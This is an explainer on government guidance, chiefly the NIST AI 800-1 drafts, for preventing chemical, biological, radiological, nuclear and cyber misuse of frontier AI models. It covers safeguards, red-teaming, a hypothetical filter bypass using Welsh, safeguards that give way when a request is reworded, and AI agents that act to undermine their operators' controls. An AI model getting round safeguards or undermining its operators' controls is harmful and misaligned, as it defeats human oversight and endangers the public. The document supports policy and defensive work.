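# Government guidance on preventing chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber misuse of frontier AI models

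## What is government guidance on misuse of frontier models, and who issues it?

Government guidance on the misuse of frontier AI models is advice from public bodies to the companies that build the most capable models on how to keep people from using them to make weapons or attack computer systems. Most of it is voluntary. The main American document is NIST AI 800-1, a draft guideline from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the US Commerce Department. Some governments also test models and their protections for developers, often before public release.

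### Models, misuse and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model that led the field in 2024 therefore no longer counts as frontier in 2026, though it can still help with any harmful task it could help with then. American official texts use a related term, "dual-use foundation model", for a broadly trained model that could also perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. "Dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. The term fits AI models because a chemistry student and a would-be poisoner can ask a model the same question about how nerve agents act on the body.

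Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a model to cause harm. It excludes accidents and harmful actions that a model takes without instruction. US agencies now advise developers on such uninstructed actions too. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, these concern AI agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls. These cases aren't misuse because no human intends the harm, though a developer might use some of the same monitoring for both.

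Misuse is usually sorted by type of weapon. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Chemical misuse would include asking a model how to make a nerve agent, and biological misuse would include asking how to make a virus spread more easily. Radiological misuse would be getting help with a weapon that scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, such as a "dirty bomb". Nuclear misuse would be getting help with designing a warhead or enriching uranium. Cyber misuse is getting help with breaking into computer systems, for instance by having a model find a flaw in a hospital's software and write the program that exploits it. The model can do much of the work of a cyberattack itself, since most of the attack happens in software, whereas someone with a perfect recipe for a chemical weapon still needs the ingredients and somewhere to mix them.

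A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder. The most familiar is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests, such as one for a nerve-agent recipe. Developers can also add a filter, a separate program that reads each question and answer. It can block instructions for growing a pathogen even if a clever prompt has got the main model to write them. Another safeguard is checking who users are, which banks call "know your customer". A company might want proof that a virologist works at a real laboratory before it gives her account fuller answers. It can also monitor accounts over time and close one whose owner spends a week asking for malware one part at a time.

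Other safeguards apply before anyone has an account. A developer can leave some material out of the training data, such as genetic sequences that make a pathogen more dangerous, so that the model learns less that could be misused. It can also keep the model's weights (its trained parameters) on secure servers. This matters a good deal because anyone can run a copy of an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer publishes, with no filter and no account, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests.

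### Guidance, standards, regulation and assistance

Guidance recommends practices, and a developer can ignore it without penalty. NIST AI 800-1 is an example. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST's January 2025 announcement of the second draft, describes the draft's contents as voluntary best practices.

A technical standard is a narrower kind of document, a specification precise enough to check whether a product or process conforms to it. In the United States, private bodies usually settle the text, with companies taking part. NIST contributes to that process but doesn't control it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes a task group that writes "zero drafts" of AI testing standards, which then enter the private-sector-led process. Like guidance, standards are often voluntary, which is one reason people confuse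 the two.

Regulation is legally binding. For example, from January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. A legislature can also make a guideline mandatory by writing it into law.

Unlike a published guideline, direct technical assistance involves people working on a particular model. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a press release of May 2026, reports that developers frequently give government evaluators a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that the evaluators can test its underlying capabilities. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

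One office may do several of these things. The mandate of CAISI, NIST's AI centre, includes working on guidelines, helping industry develop voluntary standards and leading evaluations. So a statement attributed to NIST may come from a public draft or from a private conversation about one company's unreleased model.

### Why a developer might need a government

In 2023 the frontier developers promised the president that they would attend to CBRN risks. In 2024 Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), told a reporter that the companies "all want to do a good job" but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job." Her remarks appear in FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, an article on her office's report about AI and chemical and biological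 threats.

Secrecy is part of the problem, because governments classify some of what they know about who is seeking such weapons and which technical obstacles stop them. A company whose staff have no security clearance cannot read that material, so it may struggle to tell whether an alarming answer from its model would help anyone overcome those obstacles. Some government test methods are also secret. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that the order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced AI.

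Expertise is also scarce, because few people have worked on weapons of these kinds and software companies have had little reason to hire them. The DHS report listed "inconsistent access" to chemical and biological threat expertise as a source of risk, along with the companies' differing approaches to safety. It recommended threat training for model evaluators and red teams (skilled people who try to defeat a model's safeguards), provided they pass background checks or obtain clearances. The training would include specific high-risk materials and how they spread.

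Firms must also decide what they can safely publish. To find out whether a model can help with a biological weapon, testers need hard questions and correct answers, and a good answer key is itself hazardous. Even an account of how a safeguard failed may give attackers ideas. Firms have trouble deciding what is safe to publish because so much basic science is dual-use. DHS wanted the government to help by setting criteria for keeping sensitive data, such as sequences associated with toxicity, out of public databases on which AI could train, and thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses" from language models. FedScoop noted that it was not clear what the thresholds would involve. DHS also called for common guidance among federal agencies on what to classify where AI and CBRN meet, which suggests that the agencies had not agreed on this.

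This argument is probably strongest for nuclear weapons, where governments hold most of the sensitive knowledge, and weaker for cyber, where private security companies have plenty of skilled people. Developers also know their own models better than any agency does, and Callahan ran an office that stood to gain work from the problem she described. In June 2026, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that OpenAI and others had talked with officials about the importance of CAISI and of preserving its power. The companies' support is somewhat better evidence than Callahan's account, though a company may like a voluntary testing body partly because the alternative is a regulator.

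### The bodies that issue it

NIST writes guidelines and measurement methods, and CAISI, which is part of NIST, is the developers' main contact for testing. DHS has dealt with chemical and biological threats through the office that Callahan ran. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, works with its parent department on nuclear risks. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) announced this work in October of that year. CISA, an agency within DHS, advises on protecting civilian networks and infrastructure. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, gained a more formal role in June 2026, when the White House's *PROMOTING ADVANCED ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE INNOVATION AND SECURITY* (2026) gave the NSA's director the power to decide which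 models count as "covered frontier models".

Outside the United States, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests frontier models and their safeguards and publishes research on how to test them. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. A developer that disregards the office's advice may be breaking the law, unlike one that disregards advice from NIST or UK AISI.

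### CAISI's names and mandates

CAISI has had three names in three years, though its tasks have changed less. Its history begins with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. One aim of testing, according to *EO 14110* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), was to make AI systems "resilient against misuse or dangerous modifications". NIST's US AI Safety Institute followed in November.

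President Biden set out the institute's role in a national security memorandum of 24 October 2024, the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Section 3.3(c) made the Commerce Department the government's primary point of contact with private AI developers for voluntary, unclassified testing, according to the Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024). The memorandum assigned cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons to the institute, the American Institute of Physics reported, and nuclear risks to the Energy Department. The institute also had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to issue guidance on managing the risks of dual-use foundation models, according to JD Supra's *President Biden Signs First National Security Memorandum Focused on AI*.

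NIST released its second draft of AI 800-1 on 15 January 2025. Five days later, Donald Trump took office and revoked Executive Order 14110 with Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The AI Safety Institute, which had been created as a result of the revoked order, continued to operate.

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists CAISI's tasks, which put a new emphasis on foreign rivals. CAISI was to look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems and resist burdensome regulation abroad. It was also to make voluntary agreements with developers and conduct unclassified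 evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. FedScoop judged at the time that the centre's primary role was more or less the same, and the task list supports that judgment.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the renamed centre, CAISI, more work. One item, quoted by Raunak and Cihon (2026) in *AI Incident Management*, was for NIST and CAISI to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to include AI in standards and response frameworks. When CAISI renegotiated its testing agreements with developers, NIST cited the plan as one of the sources of its instructions. By then, however, misuse had become less prominent. A March presentation by NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for CAISI, including the adoption of American AI and competition with China, but none of them names misuse, although "secure deployment" comes closest.

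Policymakers also disagreed about the centre's purpose. At a hearing in January 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, announced a bill to write CAISI into law, arguing that it is unhealthy for every administration to create a new agency. He valued CAISI's model evaluations. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supported the bill but wanted CAISI to concentrate on standards, according to MeriTalk.

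The second renaming came in autumn 2026 and stems from Executive Order 14434. Trump signed the order on 29 September, the date on the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The full text, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, does not mention CAISI. It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in official communications, and it gives the new term the old one's existing statutory definition. It does not change any agency's powers, and agencies need not revise documents they have already issued. Trump also asked for a proposed new legal definition within 60 days, so the meaning may change.

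The centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by 12 October, when CNA carried a Reuters report on it, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Its mandate barely changed. The tasks listed on its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, match those of June 2025 almost item for item, and the named risks are still cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

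The centre's chain of command may be changing. According to the Reuters report, which relays an account in The Information, the administration plans to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November an Associated Press story published by PBS News, *AP sources* (2026), described the arrangement as informal. It said officials at the centre, which was still a division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report to a White House office.

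## What does the main US guideline, NIST AI 800-1, ask developers to do?

Under NIST AI 800-1, a developer should work out who might misuse a model, and how, before training it. The developer should then plan for those risks, guard the model against theft, test what it can do, add safeguards, watch for misuse after release and publish an account of this work. The fullest version is the second public draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). NIST stopped taking comments on it in March 2025 and does not appear to have issued a final version.

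The draft addresses marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. It applies to dual-use foundation models with at least tens of billions of parameters, including those whose safeguards keep users from the dangerous capabilities. It excludes small specialised models, although NIST concedes that people can misuse many of those too. Besides weapons and cyberattacks, the draft covers sexual images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent. Most of the advice is for the company that first builds the model, with a shorter section for others, such as cloud providers, app stores and sites that host models for download.

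### Objectives, practices, recommendations and documentation

The draft has four layers. An objective is a result to aim for, such as measuring misuse risk. A practice is a way to achieve it, such as having a red team attack the safeguards. Recommendations describe what usually makes the practice work. For example, the red team should have about as much skill, time and money as the criminals it is imitating. Documentation is a record that would let someone else check the work, in this case by describing the team, its goal, its level of access and how far it got.

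NIST AI 800-1 sets out seven objectives and twenty practices. A developer may replace any practice with one of its own, and NIST suggests writing down why the replacement works at least as well. If the records are sensitive, the developer can limit sharing to national security authorities.

The following example, including its numbers, is invented to show how the objectives fit together. Tarn, a developer, is about to train a model that it expects to be good at programming.

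### Identifying and planning for misuse

Objective 1 is to identify potential misuse risk. The developer first forecasts what its model will be able to do, using "proxy models", which are models already in use with similar capabilities. It looks at how often people misuse those models, how useful they are for harmful tasks, and how well their safeguards hold. Next it writes threat profiles, each of which names an actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the tasks where the model would help, and the harm itself. It then estimates how likely each threat is and how bad the result would be.

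The documentation for this objective includes the proxy models, the list of profiles, the reasons for considering that list complete enough, and a risk assessment for each profile. NIST also suggests comparing past assessments with what happened, where the developer has that information.

One of Tarn's profiles describes a ransomware gang that locks a hospital's computers and demands payment. The gang must find a flaw in the hospital's software, write code that exploits it, spread through the network without setting off alarms, encrypt the files and collect the money. Tarn thinks its model would help a lot with finding the flaw and writing the code, but hardly at all with collecting the money. Tarn would need a separate profile for a foreign government that wanted the same flaw, because the government would use it differently.

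NIST gives no formula for marginal risk, but it does tell developers to estimate likelihood and impact and to compare them with what existing tools allow. A simple way of doing that is:

marginal risk = (number of likely actors) × (chance of an attempt) × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × (harm)

Suppose there are 200 such gangs and each has a 10% chance of attacking a hospital in a given year, which makes 20 attempts a year. Tarn expects its model to raise the share of attempts that succeed from 7% to 12%, which means one extra successful attack a year. At $10 million of harm per attack, the marginal risk is $10 million a year. The total risk is $24 million a year, but $14 million of that would exist without Tarn's model.

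This formula holds the number of attempts fixed, but easier attacks probably attract more attackers. If the model also raised the chance of an attempt from 10% to 15%, there would be 30 attempts and 3.6 successes, compared with 1.4 successes without the model, and the marginal risk would be $22 million. NIST tells developers to consider whether a model makes attacks more frequent, so a careful developer would notice this omission.

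A harder problem is that the baseline changes when other developers release models. If a rival released a free model that let gangs succeed 11% of the time, Tarn's marginal risk would fall to $2 million, though hospitals would be no safer. Successive developers could each report a small marginal risk while the total risk rose, and none of the twenty practices involves adding up the risks.

Objective 2 is to plan. For each dangerous capability it expects, the developer identifies the mitigations it would need and evidence that they would be enough, given how much risk it will tolerate. It also makes an organisational plan that covers resources, timelines, security, research on safeguards and the decision to release. The documentation should include the criteria for choosing mitigations and concrete steps to take if tests later show that they are inadequate. Tarn decides to tolerate a risk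 of $5 million a year from the ransomware profile. It budgets for a filter and identity checks, and leaves two spare months in the schedule in case these don't work.

### Protecting the model from theft

Objective 3, which applies only "if necessary", concerns unauthorised access, where someone breaks in or copies the weights. Tricking a model through an ordinary account is unauthorised use, which other objectives cover. The developer estimates how likely a theft is, including theft by its own staff, and may hire testers to try to break in. Its defences might include limits on who can reach the weights, a requirement that two people approve access, and tools that block very large transfers of data out. NIST asks for summaries of the evidence on theft and of the security measures.

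If a model is safe only as long as nobody steals it, NIST AI 800-1 recommends that developers build it only once the risk of theft is low enough, and that they adjust or halt development if they learn that the risk has risen. Tarn doubts that a ransomware gang could break into its servers, but a gang could bribe an engineer, and a stolen copy would have no filter. Tarn therefore introduces the two-person rule before training begins.

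### Testing the model and its safeguards

Objective 4 is to measure misuse risk. The developer tests the model's capabilities during training, after training and again once the model is part of a product. Cheap automated tests come first because they are good for ruling out danger. If a model can't find flaws in short, easy test programs, it is unlikely to find them in a hospital's systems. If these tests leave doubt, the developer moves on to slower, more precise ones. An appendix describes the options, from multiple-choice questions to laboratory work, including uplift studies, which measure how much the model helps people perform a task.

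NIST AI 800-1 asks evaluators to get the best performance they can out of the model by changing the prompts, connecting it to other software or training it further, which is called elicitation. If a real attacker could put in more effort than the evaluators did, the developer should allow for the difference. The developer should also check whether the test questions were in the training data, since a model that has memorised the answers will look more capable than it is.

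NIST asks that the documentation for these tests include the tasks for each threat profile, the results, a sample of the data, a method that someone else could repeat, and an analysis of what the results imply about real misuse.

The other practice under this objective is red-teaming the safeguards. NIST recommends giving the red team a definite goal, an incentive to reach it and at least as much information about the model as an attacker would have. If the team has less time or skill than real attackers, the developer can compensate by making its task easier, for example by breaking it into pieces. The developer should also consider waiving its terms of service and legal claims for the team, so that members don't have to worry about breaking the rules.

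Tarn's model does well on the easy code, so Tarn builds a mock hospital network and recruits people with roughly the skills of a gang member. Those using the model without safeguards succeed 17% of the time, above the forecast of 12%, compared with 7% for those without the model. The marginal risk is now $20 million a year. Tarn then turns the safeguards on and brings in a red team. The success rate falls to 9%, and the marginal risk falls to $4 million a year.

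### Deciding on release

Objective 5 is to mitigate the risk before release. The developer adds safeguards in proportion to the risk, collects evidence that they work before relying on them, and assesses the "residual risk" that remains. If the residual risk is too high, the developer considers modifying or delaying the release. NIST also suggests leaving a margin of safety, because attackers keep learning how to get more out of a model and get around its safeguards. The margin should be larger where the harm would be worse or the estimate is less certain. The developer records its safeguards and the evidence for them, the level of access each release gives, and why it decided the risk was acceptable.

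Tarn's $4 million is only slightly under its $5 million limit. If someone posts a way around the filter and the success rate rises to 12%, the figure rises to $10 million. Tarn therefore releases the model first to security companies whose identity it has checked, and delays the public release until it has improved the filter. An appendix to the draft lists such staged release as an example mitigation, along with filtering the training data, blocking suspicious requests, and working with outsiders on defences outside the model, such as fixing flaws in important software.

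### Watching for misuse and reporting it

Objective 6 is to monitor for misuse and respond to it. NIST suggests that a developer scan for misuse with automated tools and have people check what the tools flag, which saves money and protects users' privacy. It also suggests that the developer decide in advance who handles an incident, and perhaps hold drills.

Three of the five practices help the developer learn about problems from other people. The developer should set up channels through which staff and the public can report problems, and pay bounties to people who find flaws. It should also adopt a "safe harbor" policy, which promises not to sue or ban outside researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Much of the recommended documentation consists of the policies themselves. The developer should also summarise how it monitors each way people can get the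 model, and how it knows the monitoring works.

To meet Objective 7, disclosure, the developer publishes a report on its evaluations, its safeguards, its choice of training data and how it made its decisions, and updates the report with each major version of the model. It gives more detail to other developers and to companies that build on the model, and it sends verified cases of misuse to incident databases in a standard format. It can hold back details that would endanger the public or make a safeguard useless. The records are the report, a list of who receives what information, and a description of how the developer reports incidents.

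A researcher claims a bounty from Tarn by showing that the filter misses requests in Welsh. Tarn fixes the filter, searches its logs for anyone else who used the trick, and closes three accounts. Its next report gives the success rates from the mock hospital but leaves out the working attacks. Tarn also tells other developers about the Welsh problem, since their filters may have it too.

### Difficulties that NIST admits

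Tarn's numbers are invented. A real developer would have trouble coming up with most of them, and NIST lists seven reasons why. Nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model or reliably predict its capabilities from the data and computing power that go into it. Testers may lack a criminal's time, equipment or specialist knowledge, and imitating a criminal faithfully may be dangerous or unethical. Like the DHS report, NIST mentions that developers may lack access to experts on chemical and biological weapons.

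Harm also tends to require a chain of tasks, many of them physical, and the model may help with only a few. A model's success on one task is weak evidence of how it will do on another. Tests can overstate or understate the risk. For example, a simple benchmark may suggest a danger that more realistic tests don't confirm.

NIST's remaining difficulty is with safeguards. In January 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute called them "often underdeveloped and brittle", because a model that refuses a harmful request will often comply if the user rewords it or adds some text. There were also few ways to test whether a safeguard would hold under real conditions. This makes Tarn's drop from 17% to 9%, and the release decision based on it, less reliable, since a red team's failure to break a filter in two months does not show that thousands of users will fail over two years.

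Some who commented on the first draft thought NIST's recommendations ignored the problems it had admitted. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, complained that the recommendations assumed solutions that did not exist, and wanted NIST to call for research instead. SIIA, a software trade association, asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking.

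MIRI (2024), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very powerful AI, also found the language too optimistic. It argued instead that releasing a powerful model widely may be inappropriate if nobody can tell what it is capable of.

NIST made some concessions to the critics. In the second draft, it added a warning that these approaches "are still nascent", and it conceded in a footnote that some objectives may be difficult to achieve fully, in which case the practices mainly help developers make progress. NIST kept the practices, which seems right, because developers were releasing models in the meantime and had to do something. On MIRI's point, NIST kept its advice to allow a larger margin of safety for less certain risks, which is much milder than holding the model back.

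### How the guideline changed between drafts

NIST released the first draft on 26 July 2024 and took comments until 9 September, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). NIST says more than 70 experts responded. The first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), already had seven objectives in much the same order. The 2025 draft added the appendices on measurement, on chemical and biological misuse, and on cyber misuse, as well as the section on other companies in the supply chain.

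The biggest change to the practices concerns thresholds. In 2024 NIST told developers to define a risk threshold for each threat profile, meaning the level of misuse risk they would consider unacceptable. Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) objected in their comment, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, that risk estimates were too unreliable to settle whether to release a model. They preferred capability thresholds, which are defined by what the model can do, such as its score on a benchmark or the result of an uplift study. A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold would release it only with adequate mitigations. Risk thresholds would mainly help developers decide where to set the capability thresholds.

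The 2025 draft replaces the practice on risk thresholds with the step in which Tarn matched capabilities to mitigations. This step resembles the GovAI researchers' proposal but has no explicit threshold. A developer following the draft therefore has more room to decide, after seeing the results, how much capability is too much.

Schuett and colleagues also wanted the guideline to be more proportionate. They estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 models that met the definition's technical criteria, including size, but thought few, if any, posed serious risks. They proposed that the most extensive practices apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of those models would publish a safety framework (a policy for keeping risks acceptable) and prepare a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough for a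 stated use).

NIST kept the definition unchanged and did not add the computing threshold or a practice for frameworks or safety cases. It did note that implementation may vary with a developer's size and resources. That helps small companies, but a developer's size isn't a good guide to how dangerous its model is, since a small company can release a capable one.

NIST adopted some of the GovAI researchers' smaller suggestions but not others. It added physical security to the planning practice, but did not add advice on monitoring AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little instruction and whose misuse may not show in their written output. The researchers had also asked for reports of near misses, but NIST narrowed "incidents and hazards" to misuse incidents.

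METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, asked for more guidance on elicitation and on robust safeguards, according to a one-line summary on PulseAugur, a news aggregator. In 2024 NIST had told evaluators to test systems "reasonably optimized for performance" on the task. In 2025 it told them to maximise performance and listed further training as one way to do so. The new wording is closer to what METR asked for, though others may have asked for the same thing.

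In its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, said the objectives should follow a product's lifecycle, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. IAPS also wanted separate objectives for collecting information about misuse and for responding to it. NIST kept its list and its combined objective, and added a diagram that maps the objectives to lifecycle stages. Still, the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the added detail on lifecycle timelines.

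Industry groups wanted more guidance on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what attackers could already do with other resources. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an association of leading developers, asked NIST to clarify its approach to marginal risk and to add detail on how to use outside experts. The AI Alliance accused NIST of neglecting marginal risk, which was a little unfair, because the 2024 draft already told developers to compare a model with the other resources available to an attacker. The 2025 draft includes marginal risk in its statement of scope. The AI Alliance had also asked for guidance on the whole supply chain, and the 2025 draft added some. The AI Alliance later claimed that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations, and the drafts support that claim on these two points.

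Other edits softened the guideline. The 2024 version gave developers the options of modifying, delaying or cancelling a release that was too risky, and the 2025 version removes cancelling. An appendix used to include the option of not developing a dangerous model at all. The heading is still "Stop developing a model", but the text below it now offers only delay. NIST had told developers to rely on outside red teams that were meaningfully independent, but independence is now one factor to consider when choosing a team. NIST also dropped its recommendation that developers give information to people who could expose failings publicly.

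NIST's list of key updates omits all of these changes. The 2025 draft is more detailed than the previous version, but somewhat less demanding when following it might require a developer to give something up.

### Models with published weights

Several practices can't work once a developer has published a model's weights. Preventing theft of the weights is pointless because anyone can download them. Users can remove the safeguards, and because they run their own copies, the developer can't monitor what they ask or ban them. It also can't withdraw the model or repair existing copies. In Tarn's case, the chance of success goes back to at least 17% and the marginal risk to at least $20 million.

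The practices that come before release still work for open-weight models, and they matter more. The developer can write threat profiles and test capabilities. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data and use training methods that make safeguards harder to remove. It can offer the model through its own servers for a while before publishing the weights, and its red team can attack a copy with the safeguards removed. After publication, it can still take reports of misuse, use them to inform work on the next model, and work with hosting sites against altered copies that people distribute for harmful purposes.

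Supporters of open models thought the 2024 draft treated these models badly. Mozilla (2024) pointed out that the recommendations implied a model under central control. It suggested that NIST define "gradients of access", running from a chat window to a full download, and set out the risks of each step. Abbate and Lekas, writing for SIIA, thought NIST had treated very different models alike. The AI Alliance objected to practices that assumed a developer could withdraw access or moderate a model's behaviour after release, and wanted NIST to assign each risk to whoever was best placed to reduce it.

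TechFreedom (2024), a technology policy think tank, went further and called the draft "inherently hostile to open-source AI models". That was too strong, because the draft was voluntary and already told developers to look for other ways to spot misuse when a model's weights were widely available.

NIST's changes in 2025 mostly shifted the guideline's emphasis. It added "if necessary" to the objective on theft, recommended trying a model on the developer's own servers before publishing weights, and gave hosting sites a role. It also removed from the main text a warning that sharing weights can significantly limit a developer's options for monitoring and responding to misuse. An appendix still contains the related point that publication is very hard to reverse.

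The GovAI researchers acknowledged that open models have significant benefits, but thought developers should assess risk more extensively before publishing the weights of a highly capable model, and should not publish the weights of a model more capable than any existing one. NIST adopted neither suggestion as a practice.

Sharing responsibility along the supply chain doesn't stop a gang that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines. No hosting site or app store sees what the gang does next, so the developer's decision to publish was the last chance to stop it, apart from the hospital's own defences. An open developer's best reply is that its model adds little marginal risk if people can already download an equally capable one. The first developer to publish the most capable model can't make that argument.

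### Status of the draft

NIST AI 800-1 seems to still be a draft. NIST's page about it, last updated on 4 February 2025, announces a second draft with comments due by 15 March 2025, and there is no sign of a final version. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), updated in March 2026, describes the guideline as an active initiative, but only as of August 2025. Meanwhile, CAISI has moved on to a companion draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* is dated March 2026.

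The 2025 draft also relies partly on the revoked Executive Order 14110, which supplied its definition of a dual-use foundation model. NIST cited two other authorities, the national security memorandum of October 2024 and the National AI Initiative Act. A president cannot revoke the Act because it is a statute, so NIST could still finish the guideline.

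## What does official guidance say about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse?

Appendix D of NIST AI 800-1 is the US government's fullest public advice on CBRN misuse, but it covers only chemical and biological weapons. NIST added the sixteen-page appendix to the second draft in January 2025. There is no similar appendix for nuclear or radiological weapons. For nuclear weapons, the government instead helped one developer, Anthropic, build a filter for conversations with its Claude models. Very little public guidance deals specifically with radiological weapons.

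Appendix D of the NIST guideline focuses on four of the guideline's seven objectives, which are identifying, planning for, measuring and mitigating misuse risk. It mentions theft, monitoring and disclosure only briefly. Most of the appendix describes what developers "can" do, and NIST calls the advice "initial considerations".

### Threat profiles and expert advice

In Appendix D, the U.S. AI Safety Institute splits risk assessment between developers and government. Agencies can supply threat profiles, and developers can work out how much a model would help each actor.

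Developers can also bring in outside specialists. NIST thinks a panel is most useful when it combines scientific knowledge, such as virology or machine learning, with security experience. It suggests structured ways of collecting opinions, such as the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately and then revise them after seeing the others' estimates. It also says the developer should note where the experts still disagree.

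A profile starts with the actor. NIST puts states in a separate category because they often already have scientists and laboratories. Its three examples of other actors are an organised violent group with some money, an individual with a doctorate or similar experience, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. The developer can rate each actor on scientific skill, available time, access to materials and ability to use AI models, including getting around safeguards.

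Next, the developer considers what stands in the actor's way. A model is most likely to help with technical barriers, which are gaps in knowledge and practical skill. Operational barriers include the need for money and equipment, and suppliers who check their customers. NIST also lists motivational barriers. Someone may never attempt an attack because it looks too difficult or would require recruiting accomplices. A model could weaken both deterrents without revealing anything secret.

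To decide which scenarios to study in detail, the developer weighs how bad the harm would be, how likely models are to get actors past the barriers, and how much difference that would make. A professional laboratory may gain little from a model because it could do the work anyway, while an amateur may learn a lot and still fail for lack of equipment. NIST acknowledges that there have been few chemical or biological attacks from which to estimate a baseline. The fictional developer Tarn could look up how often ransomware gangs attack hospitals, but nobody has comparable figures for deliberate pandemics.

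NIST singles out agents that spread from person to person, since the harm could grow long after the first release. An article in Time magazine argues that this emphasis has a drawback, because safeguards built for pandemics miss chemical and explosive attacks. The criticism only partly applies to Appendix D, which doesn't cover explosives but has three sample scenarios, one of which involves a known chemical or a non-transmissible biological agent in a crowded place. But a developer that ranks scenarios by severity will probably start with pandemics and may run out of time or money before it gets to the others.

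### Testing for dangerous capabilities

The cheapest test in Appendix D is an automated benchmark with hundreds or thousands of questions. A developer can also give the model specific tasks and grade its advice for accuracy, completeness and feasibility. Specialists can question the model while imitating someone who wants harmful information. The appendix also includes uplift studies, some limited to planning or computer work and others carried out in a laboratory.

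NIST considers uplift studies generally more reliable than expert opinion, because they measure what people accomplish. Laboratory studies are the most complete and the most expensive. Participants can work on a harmless substitute with similar technical demands, so these studies don't have to involve anything dangerous.

For chemical and biological work, NIST thinks tests that are easier than the real task are often of limited use, because leading models already match human experts on many of them. The main guideline recommends easier tests as a shortcut because a model's failure on them can rule out danger, as it could have for Tarn's model in coding. A model that passes every easy biology test has to take harder ones.

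A developer with little money can compare its model with an older one that has already been tested in a laboratory study. If the new model does much worse on related questions, the developer might conclude that the risk is manageable. The developer of the most capable model can't reach that conclusion this way, because its model will usually do better than older ones.

The appendix also advises on how to design uplift studies. A study should have enough participants to rule out a worryingly large effect, and their skills should be about the same as those of the actor in the threat profile. NIST recommends testing those skills beforehand, because people are poor judges of their own ability. Participants need time to get used to the model and should have several attempts at laboratory tasks, since people tend to improve a lot after their first failure. Researchers should pay attention to anyone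 who does exceptionally well, because a small average improvement may hide one or two people who became dangerous. If different tests give conflicting results, the developer should err on the side of caution.

In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported a randomised laboratory trial that shows how hard this advice is to follow. They gave 153 novices a series of tasks that modelled the work of producing a virus. One group had help from AI models and the other had only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

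Those completion rates mean that about four people finished in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that AI nearly doubles the chance of finishing. The trial is decent evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it is weak evidence about smaller effects. Newer models may also help more.

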